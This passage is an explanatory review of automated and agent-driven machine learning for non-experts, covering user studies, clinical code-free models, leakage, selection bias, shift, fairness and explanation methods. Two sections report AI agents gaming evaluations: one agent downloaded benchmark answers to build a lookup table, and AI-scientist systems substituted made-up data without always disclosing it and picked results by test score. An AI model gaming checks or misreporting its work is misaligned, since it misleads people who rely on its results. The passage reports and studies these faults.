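Developers promote AutoML for people like the physician, but researchers who studied its users around 2020 mostly found people with technical skills. Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used it professionally for *Whither AutoML?* (2021). On average, they had been programming for ten years and doing machine learning for five. In a pilot round of recruitment, many respondents had only trained models by hand and thought this was what "automated machine learning" meant. Xin and colleagues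 concluded that complete automation was infeasible, because users kept supplying knowledge the tools lacked, and proposed dropping the name "AutoML".

For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 data scientists, analysts and managers. Eight actively used AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven only knew about it. Using the tools in practice still took considerable human effort, which had to be shared among colleagues with different skills. Participants believed that AutoML was widening the gap in knowledge about data. For *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 217 people at a multinational IT company. How much automation they wanted depended on their role and the stage of the work, and the researchers found no case for automating the whole process.

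How these teams recruited explains part of the result. Wang and colleagues accepted only people who had already worked on data-science projects, and Xin and colleagues found nine of their 16 participants through personal connections. Neither sample would have included a physician building a model alone. The studies are therefore good evidence of how skilled people work with AutoML, but not of how many unskilled people use it. In *Engineering Trustworthy Automation* (2025), Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz still described AutoML users as mainly expert data scientists, but they based this on Crisan and Fiore-Gartland and on a 2023 study.

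Interviews from 2020 cannot show whether chatbots and agents have since led people who don't program to build models. Chatbots remove the need to write code, but the clinical studies of chatbots described below don't show who uses them for this at work, because researchers typed the requests and the studies measured how good the resulting models were.

### Obtaining a working model

Thys and colleagues at Hasselt University in Belgium built NovaClass, a tool that trains models to sort texts into categories, and tested it with beginners. NovaClass adapts a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Adapting one normally takes a lot of programming, but with NovaClass the user uploads a table, picks the text columns and the label column, and clicks once. The software splits the data, handles missing values, trains the model and stores the settings needed to apply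 it to new texts. A chatbot next to the controls explains terms and suggests next steps.

Of the 24 participants, 22 had never used an AutoML tool. Eight had never trained a model, and four of the other 16 had done so only as part of a course. Their first task was to build a classifier that separates fake news from real news, and another was to sort product descriptions with a *cascade*, a chain of yes-or-no classifiers that NovaClass sets up when the user turns on a switch. All 24 built working classifiers in both tasks, and 22 could say which step of the cascade performed worst. After training a model, three participants still rated themselves extremely unconfident about doing so.

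Participants could succeed without understanding much. Many, including experienced ones, turned on the cascade as instructed and ignored the explanation of what it would do to their data.

All eight novices finished, but eight is a very small sample. If only 63% of all novices could complete these tasks, all members of a group of eight would still finish about one time in forty. Thys and colleagues also supplied labeled datasets and told participants what to predict, so nobody had to frame a question or clean the data. They reported whether participants finished, but not how accurate the resulting classifiers were.

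A University of Nottingham doctoral thesis, *Bridging the automated machine learning transparency and usability gap for non-experts* (Sahidon, 2025), supports the same conclusion for tabular data. Sahidon designed a tool called VisAutoML and found that 75% of participants could complete the model-building tasks in under five minutes with its second version. The first version had scored 61.5 out of 100 for usability, compared with 38.5 for H2O's commercial AutoML product, so interface design makes a large difference to beginners.

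### Obtaining a good model

Clinicians are the domain experts with the most published attempts at building models without code. Their studies often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks patients. If $s$ is the score that the model gives a patient,

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(\text{a random patient with the disease})>s(\text{a random patient without it})\big)$$

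ignoring ties. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two other common measures are *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that the model finds, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it that the model correctly clears.

*Automated deep learning design for medical image classification by health-care professionals* (Faes, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test. According to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*, two physicians with no experience of deep learning spent ten hours teaching themselves the basics. They then used Google's Cloud AutoML to train models on five public collections of retinal photographs, retinal scans, skin lesions and chest X-rays. On images from the same collections, the models for yes-or-no questions found between 73% and 97% of cases. Faes and colleagues considered all but one of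 their models comparable to the best that specialists had built. On images from a separate library in Edinburgh, the skin model found 49% of cases, and only 52% of its positive results were right.

A specialist's model may also do badly on images from another clinic, so this result doesn't show that the physicians' lack of training caused the problem. The models in *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology* (2022), by contrast, held up on several outside datasets. They were built with three no-code packages to sort colonoscopy images into four types, and they did as well as or better than models built by traditional methods. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a model that clinicians built without coding and that performed about as well as an earlier one by expert engineers. The model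 didn't show which features of the photographs it used, and the clinicians could only partly infer them by testing it on people with diseased retinas.

Comparisons between code-free and expert-designed models are rarely fair to either. *Comparing code-free deep learning models to expert-designed models for detecting retinal diseases* (2024) notes that different teams usually build the two models, often from different datasets. A difference in scores may therefore come from the images rather than from who built the model.

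Recent work has much the same strengths and gaps. In *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema* (Shenoy, Samra and colleagues, 2026), a clinical team with little coding experience trained models to recognise swelling of the optic disc caused by raised pressure in the skull, which can be a sign of a brain tumour. Harmless-looking deposits called drusen can resemble this swelling. The team used 813 images from 289 patients in Leicester and platforms from Amazon, Google and Medic Mind. The AUROC for telling the swelling apart from drusen and normal discs was 0.90 with Amazon's platform, 0.88 with Google's and 0.82 with Medic Mind's. The team cites values of 0.89 to 0.99 for specialists' systems, but those systems used a different kind of image. The team had no data from another hospital.

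*Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a review of models that predict the risk of diabetes, also found that only a small subset of studies tested their models on outside data or by following new patients, and that performance sometimes dropped when they did. Most of the studies combined limited automation with manual data preparation, so good results were often partly the work of a specialist.

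### Chatbots as model builders

A chatbot allows a stricter comparison because it and a specialist can work on the same tables. In *Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies*, Tayebi Arasteh, Han and colleagues (2024) gave data from four published clinical studies to ChatGPT, using a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could run code. They briefly described each study and asked for the best model, but gave no advice on machine learning. Each analysis took less than five minutes. A data scientist on the team, who had five years' experience, then rebuilt and tuned the best published model for each dataset.

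| What the model predicts | Patients in training and test sets | AUROC as published | AUROC of data scientist's version | AUROC of ChatGPT's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a rare hormone-producing tumour | 493 and 295 | 0.942 | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| Oesophageal cancer and its precursors | 7,899 and 6,698 | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| Inherited hearing loss | 1,209 and 569 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
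| Cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease | 1,712 and 430 | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.954 |

None of the differences between ChatGPT's models and the data scientist's were statistically significant. The test patients for three of the datasets came from a separate cohort, which makes the result more convincing than a random split would. The amyloidosis model was tested only on a random fifth of the original data.

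ChatGPT achieved this with very little searching for settings. For both the tumour and the cancer data, it chose boosted trees with 100 trees, a depth of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the defaults in scikit-learn, a standard Python library. It used no validation set for either. On clean tables with informative columns, a specialist apparently had little to gain by tuning.

In the hearing-loss data, ChatGPT's way of filling a gap in the genetic data seemed better informed than the data scientist's. ChatGPT used zero, with the explanation that geneticists often treat an undetected variant as absent, while the data scientist, who knew little genetics, used the median. This is a weak example because the training data had only one missing value among 1,209 patients.

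The study does not show that an untrained clinician would have done as well. Researchers wrote the prompts and checked the models, and earlier teams had already defined the outcomes and curated the tables. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues list performance on messier hospital data and with different prompts as open questions. They also could not rule out that GPT-4's training data included two of the original studies.

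Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, had a newer model, ChatGPT-o3, write a program to predict which elderly patients with a broken hip would die within a year. The data came from 2,604 patients who had surgery at one Israeli hospital, 36.9% of whom died within that time. The program used TPOT, the tool that evolves pipelines, and the team ran it unchanged. The resulting model had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.846 for the team's best hand-built model.

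Those two numbers look interchangeable, but the models behave quite differently. For 1,000 patients with the same death rate, the reported error rates for training on the original data work out as follows:

| | Deaths it predicts | Deaths it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model built by hand | 216 | 153 | 61 |
| Model from ChatGPT and TPOT | 327 | 42 | 230 |

The automated model correctly predicts 111 more deaths than the hand-built model but raises 169 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a death is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That seems likely if an alarm leads only to closer follow-up, but if it leads to something burdensome, the hand-built model could be better.

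Shuchami and colleagues present the automated approach as a practical option for clinicians without technical expertise, but they wrote the prompt to reproduce the method of their manual analysis, so ChatGPT started from a specialist's plan. They tested neither model on patients from another hospital.

GPT-4 and o3 are both old by now, and a current agent would probably write better code, as the medal rates on MLE-bench suggest.

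### Telling whether the model is good

ChatGPT's oesophageal cancer model had a sensitivity of 45.7%, so it missed about 54 of every 100 people with cancer or a precursor. The published model, with a sensitivity of 94.5%, would have missed five or six. ChatGPT's model still had an accuracy of 98.5% and the highest AUROC of ChatGPT's results in the comparison above. Only about 2% of the test patients had the disease, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model can detect it, as with the model that predicted no strokes.

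AUROC did not reveal the problem because it measures only ranking. Someone also has to choose the cut-off that turns a risk into a yes or no, and ChatGPT's model ranked patients well but classified very few of them as positive. A lower cut-off would probably have caught most of the missed cancers but caused more false alarms. The data scientist's version had nearly the same fault, with a sensitivity of 49.7%, so experience alone did not prevent it. A physician who saw only the accuracy and the AUROC would have no reason to look further, whereas someone who knows that sensitivity matters in screening can at least see the fault in the table of results and adjust the cut-off.

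Another common score, F1, can hide a similar difference. It combines *precision*, the share of positive results that are right, with sensitivity:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

Shenoy and colleagues trained models on Amazon's platform and Medic Mind's to separate severe swelling of the optic disc from milder cases, and both models reached an F1 score of 0.79. Amazon's model found 92% of the severe cases, but 31% of its "severe" results were wrong. Medic Mind's model found only 65% of the severe cases, but all of its "severe" results were correct. A clinic that wants to refer every severe case quickly would do better with Amazon's model, but it couldn't tell that from the F1 scores.

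In the third NovaClass task, Thys and colleagues tested whether people could spot this kind of problem by asking them to find out why a classifier performed badly. The cause was label imbalance, meaning that some categories had far more examples than others, as healthy patients outnumber stroke patients in the physician's table. Seventeen of the 24 participants identified it. Eighteen were at least somewhat sure they had, so at least one of them was wrong. Fifteen used the chatbot for their diagnosis, more than used any other feature, even though several participants noticed it giving made-up or imprecise answers during the study.

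Novices and experienced users differed most in how they rated their own understanding. The median rating for "I understand the model evaluation metrics" was 5 out of 5 among experienced users and 2.5 among the eight novices, four of whom answered 2 or lower. Novices also rated their understanding of the data, the tool and the overall process lower than experienced users did, with a novice median of 4 for both the tool and the process. Participants can misjudge their own understanding, and because about a dozen questions were tested one by one, one of the differences could be due to chance.

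Seventeen participants also said they would deploy their model in the real world. The most common reason, cited by ten of them, was a high accuracy or F1 score. One experienced user gave a better reason, which was that the model had not labelled any fake article as real, the worst mistake it could make in that user's view. The seven who declined mostly complained that they couldn't see inside the process. They wanted to know, as a specialist would, what the model based its decisions on, what the software had done to the data, or whether the test data was too similar to the training data.

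Seventeen of the 24 participants diagnosed the fault, which is consistent with a rate of anywhere from about half to 85% among similar users. Thys and colleagues report the diagnosis and deployment results only for the whole group. Two-thirds of the group had trained models before, so the rate among novices may well be lower. Some evidence suggests that better design helps. In Sahidon's comparison, people who used the first version of VisAutoML gave about 21% more correct answers on a knowledge test than people who used H2O's product. However, answering questions about a tool is easier than finding a fault that nobody has pointed out.

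Some clinical teams that use code-free tools acknowledge how much they had to know. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* warns that users of a code-free platform still need expertise in method to find representative patients and reliable diagnoses, choose the metrics, look for bias and arrange a test on outside data. That project used Google's platform, which does not disclose the final network's architecture and may change over time, so an outside specialist would have trouble rebuilding the model to check it.

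A team has to know how to split the data, for example. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* recommends that future studies keep all images of one person in the same part of the data, because a model has an unfair advantage when it is tested on people whose scans it trained on. Shenoy and colleagues had done this, and had chosen their three platforms partly because each allowed it. They also evaluated the finished models with their own script. A physician who had never heard of the problem would have no reason to look for a platform that can keep each person's images together.

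## Errors that an automated pipeline does not report

When a script crashes, an agent reads the error message and repairs the script. Other errors produce no message, and the pipeline finishes with a high score, either because something has inflated the score or because it measures the wrong thing. The physician then sees much the same screen as they would for a good model.

### Data leakage

Suppose one column of the stroke table records whether a doctor referred the patient to a rehabilitation clinic. Most referrals followed a stroke, so the column reveals the label. Of the 1,000 test patients, 50 had a stroke, and doctors referred 45 of them. They also referred 19 of the other 950, for reasons such as a broken hip. A model that uses only this column finds 90% of the strokes and has an accuracy of 97.6%. For a patient who visits the physician today, the column is still empty because any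 stroke has yet to happen. In use, the model would predict that almost nobody will have a stroke.

Setting test patients aside does not expose the error, because their rows contain the referral column too. An automatic search makes the problem worse because it favours whatever lowers the validation loss, and this column lowers it more than any legitimate one could. To find the error, someone has to know when hospital staff filled in the column, and the table may not record that.

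Trained researchers make mistakes of this kind too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed published cases of leakage and in 2023 reported 329 affected papers in 17 fields, according to *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026). *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) puts the count at 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. These counts cover only known cases, so they grow as more people look, and they do not show what share of all papers has the problem. Samsonau does cite a rough figure for one field, where 45% of the brain-scan studies checked in a meta-analysis used procedures consistent with leakage.

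Coding mistakes can also cause leakage, even when every column is legitimate. Roth measured several such mistakes on 2,047 datasets. The examples from the stroke table are illustrations.

| What the pipeline does | In the stroke table | Rise in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the data before splitting it | Fills empty blood-pressure fields with the median of all 5,000 patients | At most 0.005 |
| Trains on rows that it is later scored on | The same visit appears twice, once in each part | 0.004 to 0.024 |
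| Uses the test set repeatedly to choose a model | Tries 20 models and reports the best test score | 0.040 |

Preparing the data before the split, the mistake that textbooks usually warn about first, therefore did almost no harm. Agents seem prone to it. In *SEMPIPES*, Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026) examined published pipelines from AIDE and another system, CatDB, and found scripts from both that joined the training and test data before scaling columns or filling in missing values. They suspect that language models learned this from Kaggle, where entrants only need to do well on one known test set. They call their check superficial and give three examples per system, so it does not show how common the mistake is. If Roth's measurements hold for these pipelines, it had little effect on their scores.

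Building features from the label does far more damage. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a Kaggle contest in which an agent, running without its leakage checker, used the target column to construct new features. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. The damage was visible because Kaggle withholds the test labels, so the agent could not build the same features for the test rows. The physician's table has labels for all 5,000 patients, so a script that built such features before splitting the table would also do well on her test patients, and the fault would appear only in the clinic.

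### Choosing the luckiest model

A pipeline without any leakage can still overstate how good its model is. Suppose a search tries 500 models that are all equally good, each of them right about 80% of patients in general, and scores them on 400 validation patients. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{400}}=0.02$$

If the scores are independent, the highest of 500 lies on average about 3.04 standard errors above the true value:

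$$\mathbb E[\text{best score}]\approx0.80+3.04\times0.02\approx0.86$$

The tool displays 86% accuracy, but the physician gets a model that is right 80% of the time. This six-point generalisation gap appears even though nothing went wrong in any single training run. The gap grows slowly with the number of candidate models, from about three points for 10 to nearly eight for 10,000. It shrinks faster with more validation data, and with 1,000 validation patients the best of the 500 models would appear to score about 84%.

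Real candidates are not independent. They learn from the same patients, so they tend to be wrong about the same difficult cases. If the validation set happens to contain many easy patients, all the scores rise together, which does not help one model overtake another. Only the part of the luck that the models do not share affects the choice. When any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

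$$\mathbb E[\text{best score}]\approx0.80+3.04\times0.02\times\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.75 halves the gap, so the best model appears to score 83%. Differences in true quality reduce the gap further, because a mediocre model then needs a lot of luck to rank first.

Agents are harder to analyse because they use each score to decide what to try next, and can gradually fit their programs to the particular patients in the validation set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that this can in principle create a large gap between validation scores and performance on new patients, but starts from the view that the gap stays small in ordinary research and tries to explain why.

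For current agents the gap is large enough to matter. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Edan Toledo and colleagues on MLE-bench. If the agents had submitted the program with the best test score instead of the best validation score, their medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Nobody can choose this way in practice, and part of the gain would be luck with the test cases, but the result shows that agents had often produced a better program than the one they submitted.

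Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, then looked for the cause by running their own agent on 30 MLE-bench tasks in two ways. In the first, the agent split the data itself and reported its own validation scores. Its submissions ranked above 56.8% of human entrants on average after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so the two extra days did not improve its ranking. In the second, the researchers fixed the split in advance, hid the validation labels and scored every program outside the agent's reach. The average was then 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

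They attribute the difference to noisy scoring and not to programs that had memorised the validation data, because picking the final program with data the search had never used gave almost the same result as picking it with the data that had guided the search. This fits the calculation above. When each program draws its own validation patients, the random errors in the scores are less correlated, so $\rho$ falls and the luckiest program gains more. Bugs can distort the selection more than luck does. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw faulty scoring code produce perfect validation scores, which no correctly scored program could then beat. Their two versions differ in several ways, though, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of hiding the labels from that of fixing the split.

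Hiding the labels from an agent does not help if it can find the answers elsewhere. The same team ran its agent on 20 tasks from recent research and beat the best published result on 11. After reading all the code, the team flagged five of those 11 results. In one, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers from the web and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. The physician's records are not on the web, so her agent could not do this, but it could still use the rehabilitation column already in her table.

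### The wrong target or metric

The label column leaves out strokes that other hospitals treated, and it can miss more of them in some groups of patients than in others. Suppose half of the 1,000 test patients live near the hospital and half live far away, and 36 people in each half had a stroke. The hospital treated 34 of the nearby patients and 16 of the distant ones, which gives the 50 strokes in the table. A model trained on such records will estimate that distant patients have roughly half the risk of nearby ones, although their true risk is the same. Including distance as an input improves the model's score, because the test labels have the same gap as the training labels.

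A fresh or larger test set from the same records would not reveal this, because the score measures agreement with the label column, and the model does agree with it better. The physician would have to compare the labels with an outside source, such as a regional stroke register.

A badly chosen metric goes unnoticed for a similar reason. The software uses the same metric to choose the model and to report its performance. If that metric is accuracy, the software selects the model that predicts no strokes and reports that it is 95% accurate.

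### Patients unlike those in the table

A test score estimates how well a model does on patients like those in the table. If $P$ is the population that the table came from and $Q$ is the population the clinic will see, the test set estimates the first of these losses and the physician needs the second:

$$R_P(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big],\qquad R_Q(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

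No number of extra rows from $P$ will reveal the difference between them. This difference in the data is called *distribution shift*, and a small administrative change can cause it. For example, if nurses leave the blood-pressure field empty for patients who look healthy, a model can use an empty field as a sign of low risk. If the hospital then buys software that does not accept empty fields, the model loses one of its best clues and will overestimate the risk of healthy people, even though the patients have not changed. Its test score stays the same because it was measured before the new software arrived.

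A benchmark from engineering tests automated tools under this kind of condition. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents data from machines such as bearings, batteries and turbofan engines. Typical tasks were to diagnose a fault or to estimate how long a part would last. Each agent had two hours to build a predictor, which the researchers then ran on machines that the agent had never seen or, for three of the 24 datasets, under operating conditions it had never seen. The score is the percentage by which the predictor reduces the error of two simple untuned models:

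$$S=100\,\max\!\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{E}{B}\Big)$$

where $E$ is the predictor's error and $B$ is the average error of the simple models. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 43.0, and the AutoML systems reached less than half of that.

Average scores are of limited use to someone who runs a tool once. Five of Astra's 58 predictors did worse than the simple models, as did 12 of the 58 from GPT-6 Luna, a weaker agent. Some of these failures were severe enough that Astra's average dropped from 43.0 to 33.8 when Chen and colleagues allowed scores below zero. Two runs of the same agent on the same dataset could differ by more than 30 points. Before the deadline, an agent could check that its predictor ran but not how well it did on the hidden machines, so it submitted bad predictors in the same form as good ones.

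Results for machines may not hold for patients. The benchmark also tested every predictor only on unfamiliar machines, so the scores do not show how much accuracy each one lost in moving from familiar machines. The skin model that two physicians built with Google's tool gives a sense of that loss in medicine, as it found only 49% of cases on images from another library. The benchmark does show that a stronger agent reduces the risk without removing it.

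Published scores can hide the same problem. Researchers using a well-known set of recordings of bearings have often put pieces of one recording in both the training and the test data, which is the same mistake as splitting one person's scans between the two.

### Groups with different error rates

An average can also hide a model's poor performance on one group. For example, the model that catches 35 of the 50 strokes in the test set might have been tested on 800 patients who have been coming to the hospital for years and 200 new patients with short records.

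| | Patients | Strokes | Strokes the model catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long records | 800 | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Short records | 200 | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 35 (70%) |

The tool reports 70%. Improving the second row would do little for the score that the search optimizes, because those patients contribute only a fifth of the cases to the average. If people with short records are mostly recent immigrants, the model will miss strokes mainly among them.

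Software can calculate these rates once someone specifies which groups to compare, and it could discard any model whose rates differ too much. This requires a column that identifies the group, which hospitals do not always have, and enough cases. Three strokes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so even this large difference is uncertain. A smaller group, such as women under 60 with short records, might contain one stroke or none.

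Somebody must also decide what equal treatment means. Let $p$ be the share of a group that will have a stroke, $s$ the model's sensitivity and $f$ the share of healthy patients who get a false alarm. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

A model can be fair to two groups by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose it has $s=0.7$ and $f=0.1$ in both groups, but 10% of the first group will have a stroke and only 2% of the second. Then 44% of the alarms are right in the first group and 12.5% in the second, so people in the second group would undergo far more unnecessary examinations for each stroke caught. Equalising the precision would make the sensitivity or the rate of false alarms unequal. An automatic search can enforce whichever kind of equality the physician selects, but it cannot work out from the data which one to enforce.

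Leakage also makes this comparison unreliable. Roth treats leakage and unfairness as separate problems with separate causes, but points out that if test data have leaked into a model's training, nobody can trust a fairness measurement made on that data.

### Faults in papers that agents wrote

The faults so far were illustrated with an invented table. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested which of them occur when software does all the work. It examined two *AI scientist* systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which are agents that propose an idea, run the experiments and write a paper about them.

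The researchers invented a task that the language models could not have seen before. Each case is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether the answer is accept or reject. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they could set a separate trap for each of four faults.

| Fault | How they tested for it | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
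|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Offered 20 datasets of graded difficulty under meaningless names | Not found, but in 82% of selections it took the first four on the list | Found: 47% of choices were from the easiest group when it saw earlier scores, 18% when it did not |
| Using test data in training | Made some labels wrong, so that no honest model could exceed a known score | Not found | Not found |
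| Reporting only the flattering metric | Offered two equally valid metrics that disagreed | Not found, but the choice depended on which metric came first | Not found, but 16 of 40 runs reported neither metric |
| Choosing results by test score | Swapped the test scores of good and bad candidates | Found | Found |

The leakage trap flips 20% of the labels, which limits even a perfect model to a score of about 80%. A score well above that suggests that the system had access to the answers. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, but the code showed that it had instead replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. The finished papers did not always mention this, so a reader could mistake the score for a result on the original problem. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs.

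For the test-score trap, Luo and colleagues ranked five candidate experiments by their results on the training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst score, and changed nothing else. A system that ignored the test set would choose as before. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the lowest-ranked candidate, but after the reversal it did so in 49% of 200 trials. In Agent Laboratory, that share rose from 1% to 10%, and the share of trials in which it picked the top-ranked candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. Both systems thus use the test set as a second validation set. The scores in their papers then include the selection luck calculated above, and no untouched data remain to correct them.

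The two systems are a small sample, and both ran on language models that are now old. A better model might invent data less often, but the systems might still select by test score, because their developers let the component that picks the winner see the test results.

Luo and colleagues also tested how well a language model could detect the faults afterwards. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of them sound, and inserted faults by hand where too few had occurred naturally. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For data leakage, the logs and code raised its accuracy from 46% to 80%.

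The evidence of these errors is mostly in the records rather than the report, so a physician whose tool shows her only a summary would not see most of it. Even with all the records, the language model missed 22% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty instead of one in two, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would be faulty.

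### Software that looks for leakage

Automated checks might catch these errors, even if automation causes them. Developers have tried at least three approaches, and each catches some kinds of leakage.

MLE-STAR passes every script to a second language model before running it. For efficiency, this checker reads only the code that prepares the data, and rewrites that code if it finds a leak. In one example, the script filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and the checker changed it to use only the training data. Nam and colleagues also credit the checker with preventing the drop in test accuracy in their Kaggle contest. One contest does not show how often the checker misses a leak, and it cannot catch faults in the code that scores or selects models because it does not read that code.

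Roth's software is designed to make leaking workflows impossible to run. It offers eight operations, such as splitting, fitting and assessing, and tracks which rows belong to which part of the data. It blocks training on test rows or on data that it has not split. It also allows only one final assessment per test set. The first call marks the test set as used, so a second call fails. This prevents the mistake that inflated scores most in his measurements.

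Users can get around it, and Roth lists some of the ways himself. A user can start a new session and split the table again, or alter the columns before the split. The operation that makes predictions has no restrictions, so a script could presumably predict for the test patients any number of times and calculate the score itself. Roth has not yet tested whether people who use his software make fewer errors.

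A third option is to scan finished code. Samsonau's program, scicode-lint, uses a small language model to run 66 fixed checks on a file, such as whether the code computes averages before splitting the data. On hand-labelled Kaggle notebooks, it found every case of leakage through data preparation, though 35% of its warnings of this kind were false. It found only 18% of the cases of repeated test-set use, and none in which training and test rows overlapped. This is nearly the reverse of the order of harm that Roth measured, since the scanner is best at finding the least harmful mistake.

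Other scanners do better than scicode-lint on these faults. Samsonau acknowledges that older tools, which trace how data move through a program, are more precise for the few types of leakage they cover. One by Yang and colleagues from 2022 covers three types, including repeated testing, and was right in 92.9% of its validation cases.

| Check | What it examines | What it catches | What it misses |
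|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-STAR's checker | The data-preparation part of a script | Joint preparation of training and test data, features built from the label | Faults elsewhere in the script |
| Roth's rules | Each operation as it runs | Training on test rows, a second final assessment | New splits in a later session, changes before the split |
| scicode-lint | One file of finished code | Preparation before the split | Most repeated testing, all overlapping rows |

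All three check what the code does with the table, and in the rehabilitation referral case the code does nothing wrong. It splits the patients correctly, trains on one part and uses the test set once. Roth says that his rules cannot detect a column that contains the target under another name. A language model might flag a column called "rehabilitation referral after discharge", but many columns in hospital databases have names like "REF_2", and someone at the hospital would have to explain what that name means and when staff fill the column in.

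## Automatically generated explanations of a model's predictions

The physician could look for a column like "REF_2" in the explanation that comes with her model. Common explanation methods in AutoML tools include permutation importance and surrogate trees, which describe the model as a whole, and LIME and SHAP, which explain a single prediction, such as one patient's 12% risk of stroke.

### Permutation importance

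Permutation importance measures how much a model's score drops when one column stops being informative. The software needs the finished model, a set of labelled rows and a metric. It shuffles one column, so that each patient gets some other patient's age, for example, and then scores the model again. If $s(f,D)$ is the score of model $f$ on data $D$, and $D_j^{(k)}$ is the data after the $k$-th shuffle of column $j$, the importance of that column is

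$$I_j=s(f,D)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s\big(f,D_j^{(k)}\big)$$

If a model's AUROC is 0.80 and falls to 0.71 on average when the software shuffles the age values, age has an importance of 0.09. The user sees the features ranked by importance in a bar chart.

The chart doesn't show whether a high value raises or lowers the predicted risk, or which columns mattered for a particular patient. The importance scores also depend on the metric. If the metric is accuracy, a model that never predicts a stroke scores 95% whichever column the software shuffles, so every column gets an importance of zero.

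Closely related columns distort the chart. Suppose the outcome is exactly $10x_1$, where $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the table also contains $x_2$, a copy of $x_1$. If a model computes $10x_1$, shuffling $x_1$ raises its mean squared error from 0 to 200. A model that computes $5x_1+5x_2$ makes the same predictions on unshuffled data, but shuffling either column raises its error to only 50, so each looks a quarter as important as $x_1$ does in the first model.

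Shuffling also creates patients who could not exist, such as a 30-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. A feature's measured importance then depends heavily on how the model extrapolates to cases unlike any it trained on. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch on this problem.

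### Surrogate trees and LIME

A surrogate tree is a shallow decision tree that imitates a complex model. The software runs the complex model on a table of data, replaces the table's labels with the model's predictions, and trains the tree to reproduce them. The user sees the tree as a flowchart of questions, usually with a faithfulness score. For yes-or-no predictions, this score can be the share of rows where the tree and the model agree.

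A surrogate can have a high faithfulness score without explaining anything about the model. The stroke model that caught 35 of 50 strokes and raised 100 false alarms flagged 135 of the 1,000 test patients. A surrogate that never flags anyone agrees with it about the other 865, which gives a faithfulness of 86.5%. Even a surrogate that agrees much more often may use a column that the model doesn't, if that column is closely related to one the model uses.

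LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a surrogate around one case. As Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, describes it, the software makes many slightly altered versions of the patient and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original patient $x$:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

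Here $G$ is the set of simple models allowed, often linear ones, and $\mathcal L$ measures how badly $g$ approximates the model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$. The penalty $\Omega$ grows with the complexity of $g$. The user sees a few bars, one for each feature $g$ uses.

The bars do not show how large the neighbourhood was, though its size can change how important a feature looks. Suppose the model estimates a risk of 8% below the age of 70 and 15% from 70 on, and the patient is 66. If LIME varies her age by up to two years, the prediction never changes and age looks irrelevant. If it varies her age by up to ten years, age looks important. LIME also generates the altered versions at random, so a second run can produce different bars.

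Simple imitations of the whole model can be more useful than LIME. Galinkin describes an experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification. LIME did not help them do this, but a linear model trained on the language model's predictions helped significantly.

### Shapley values

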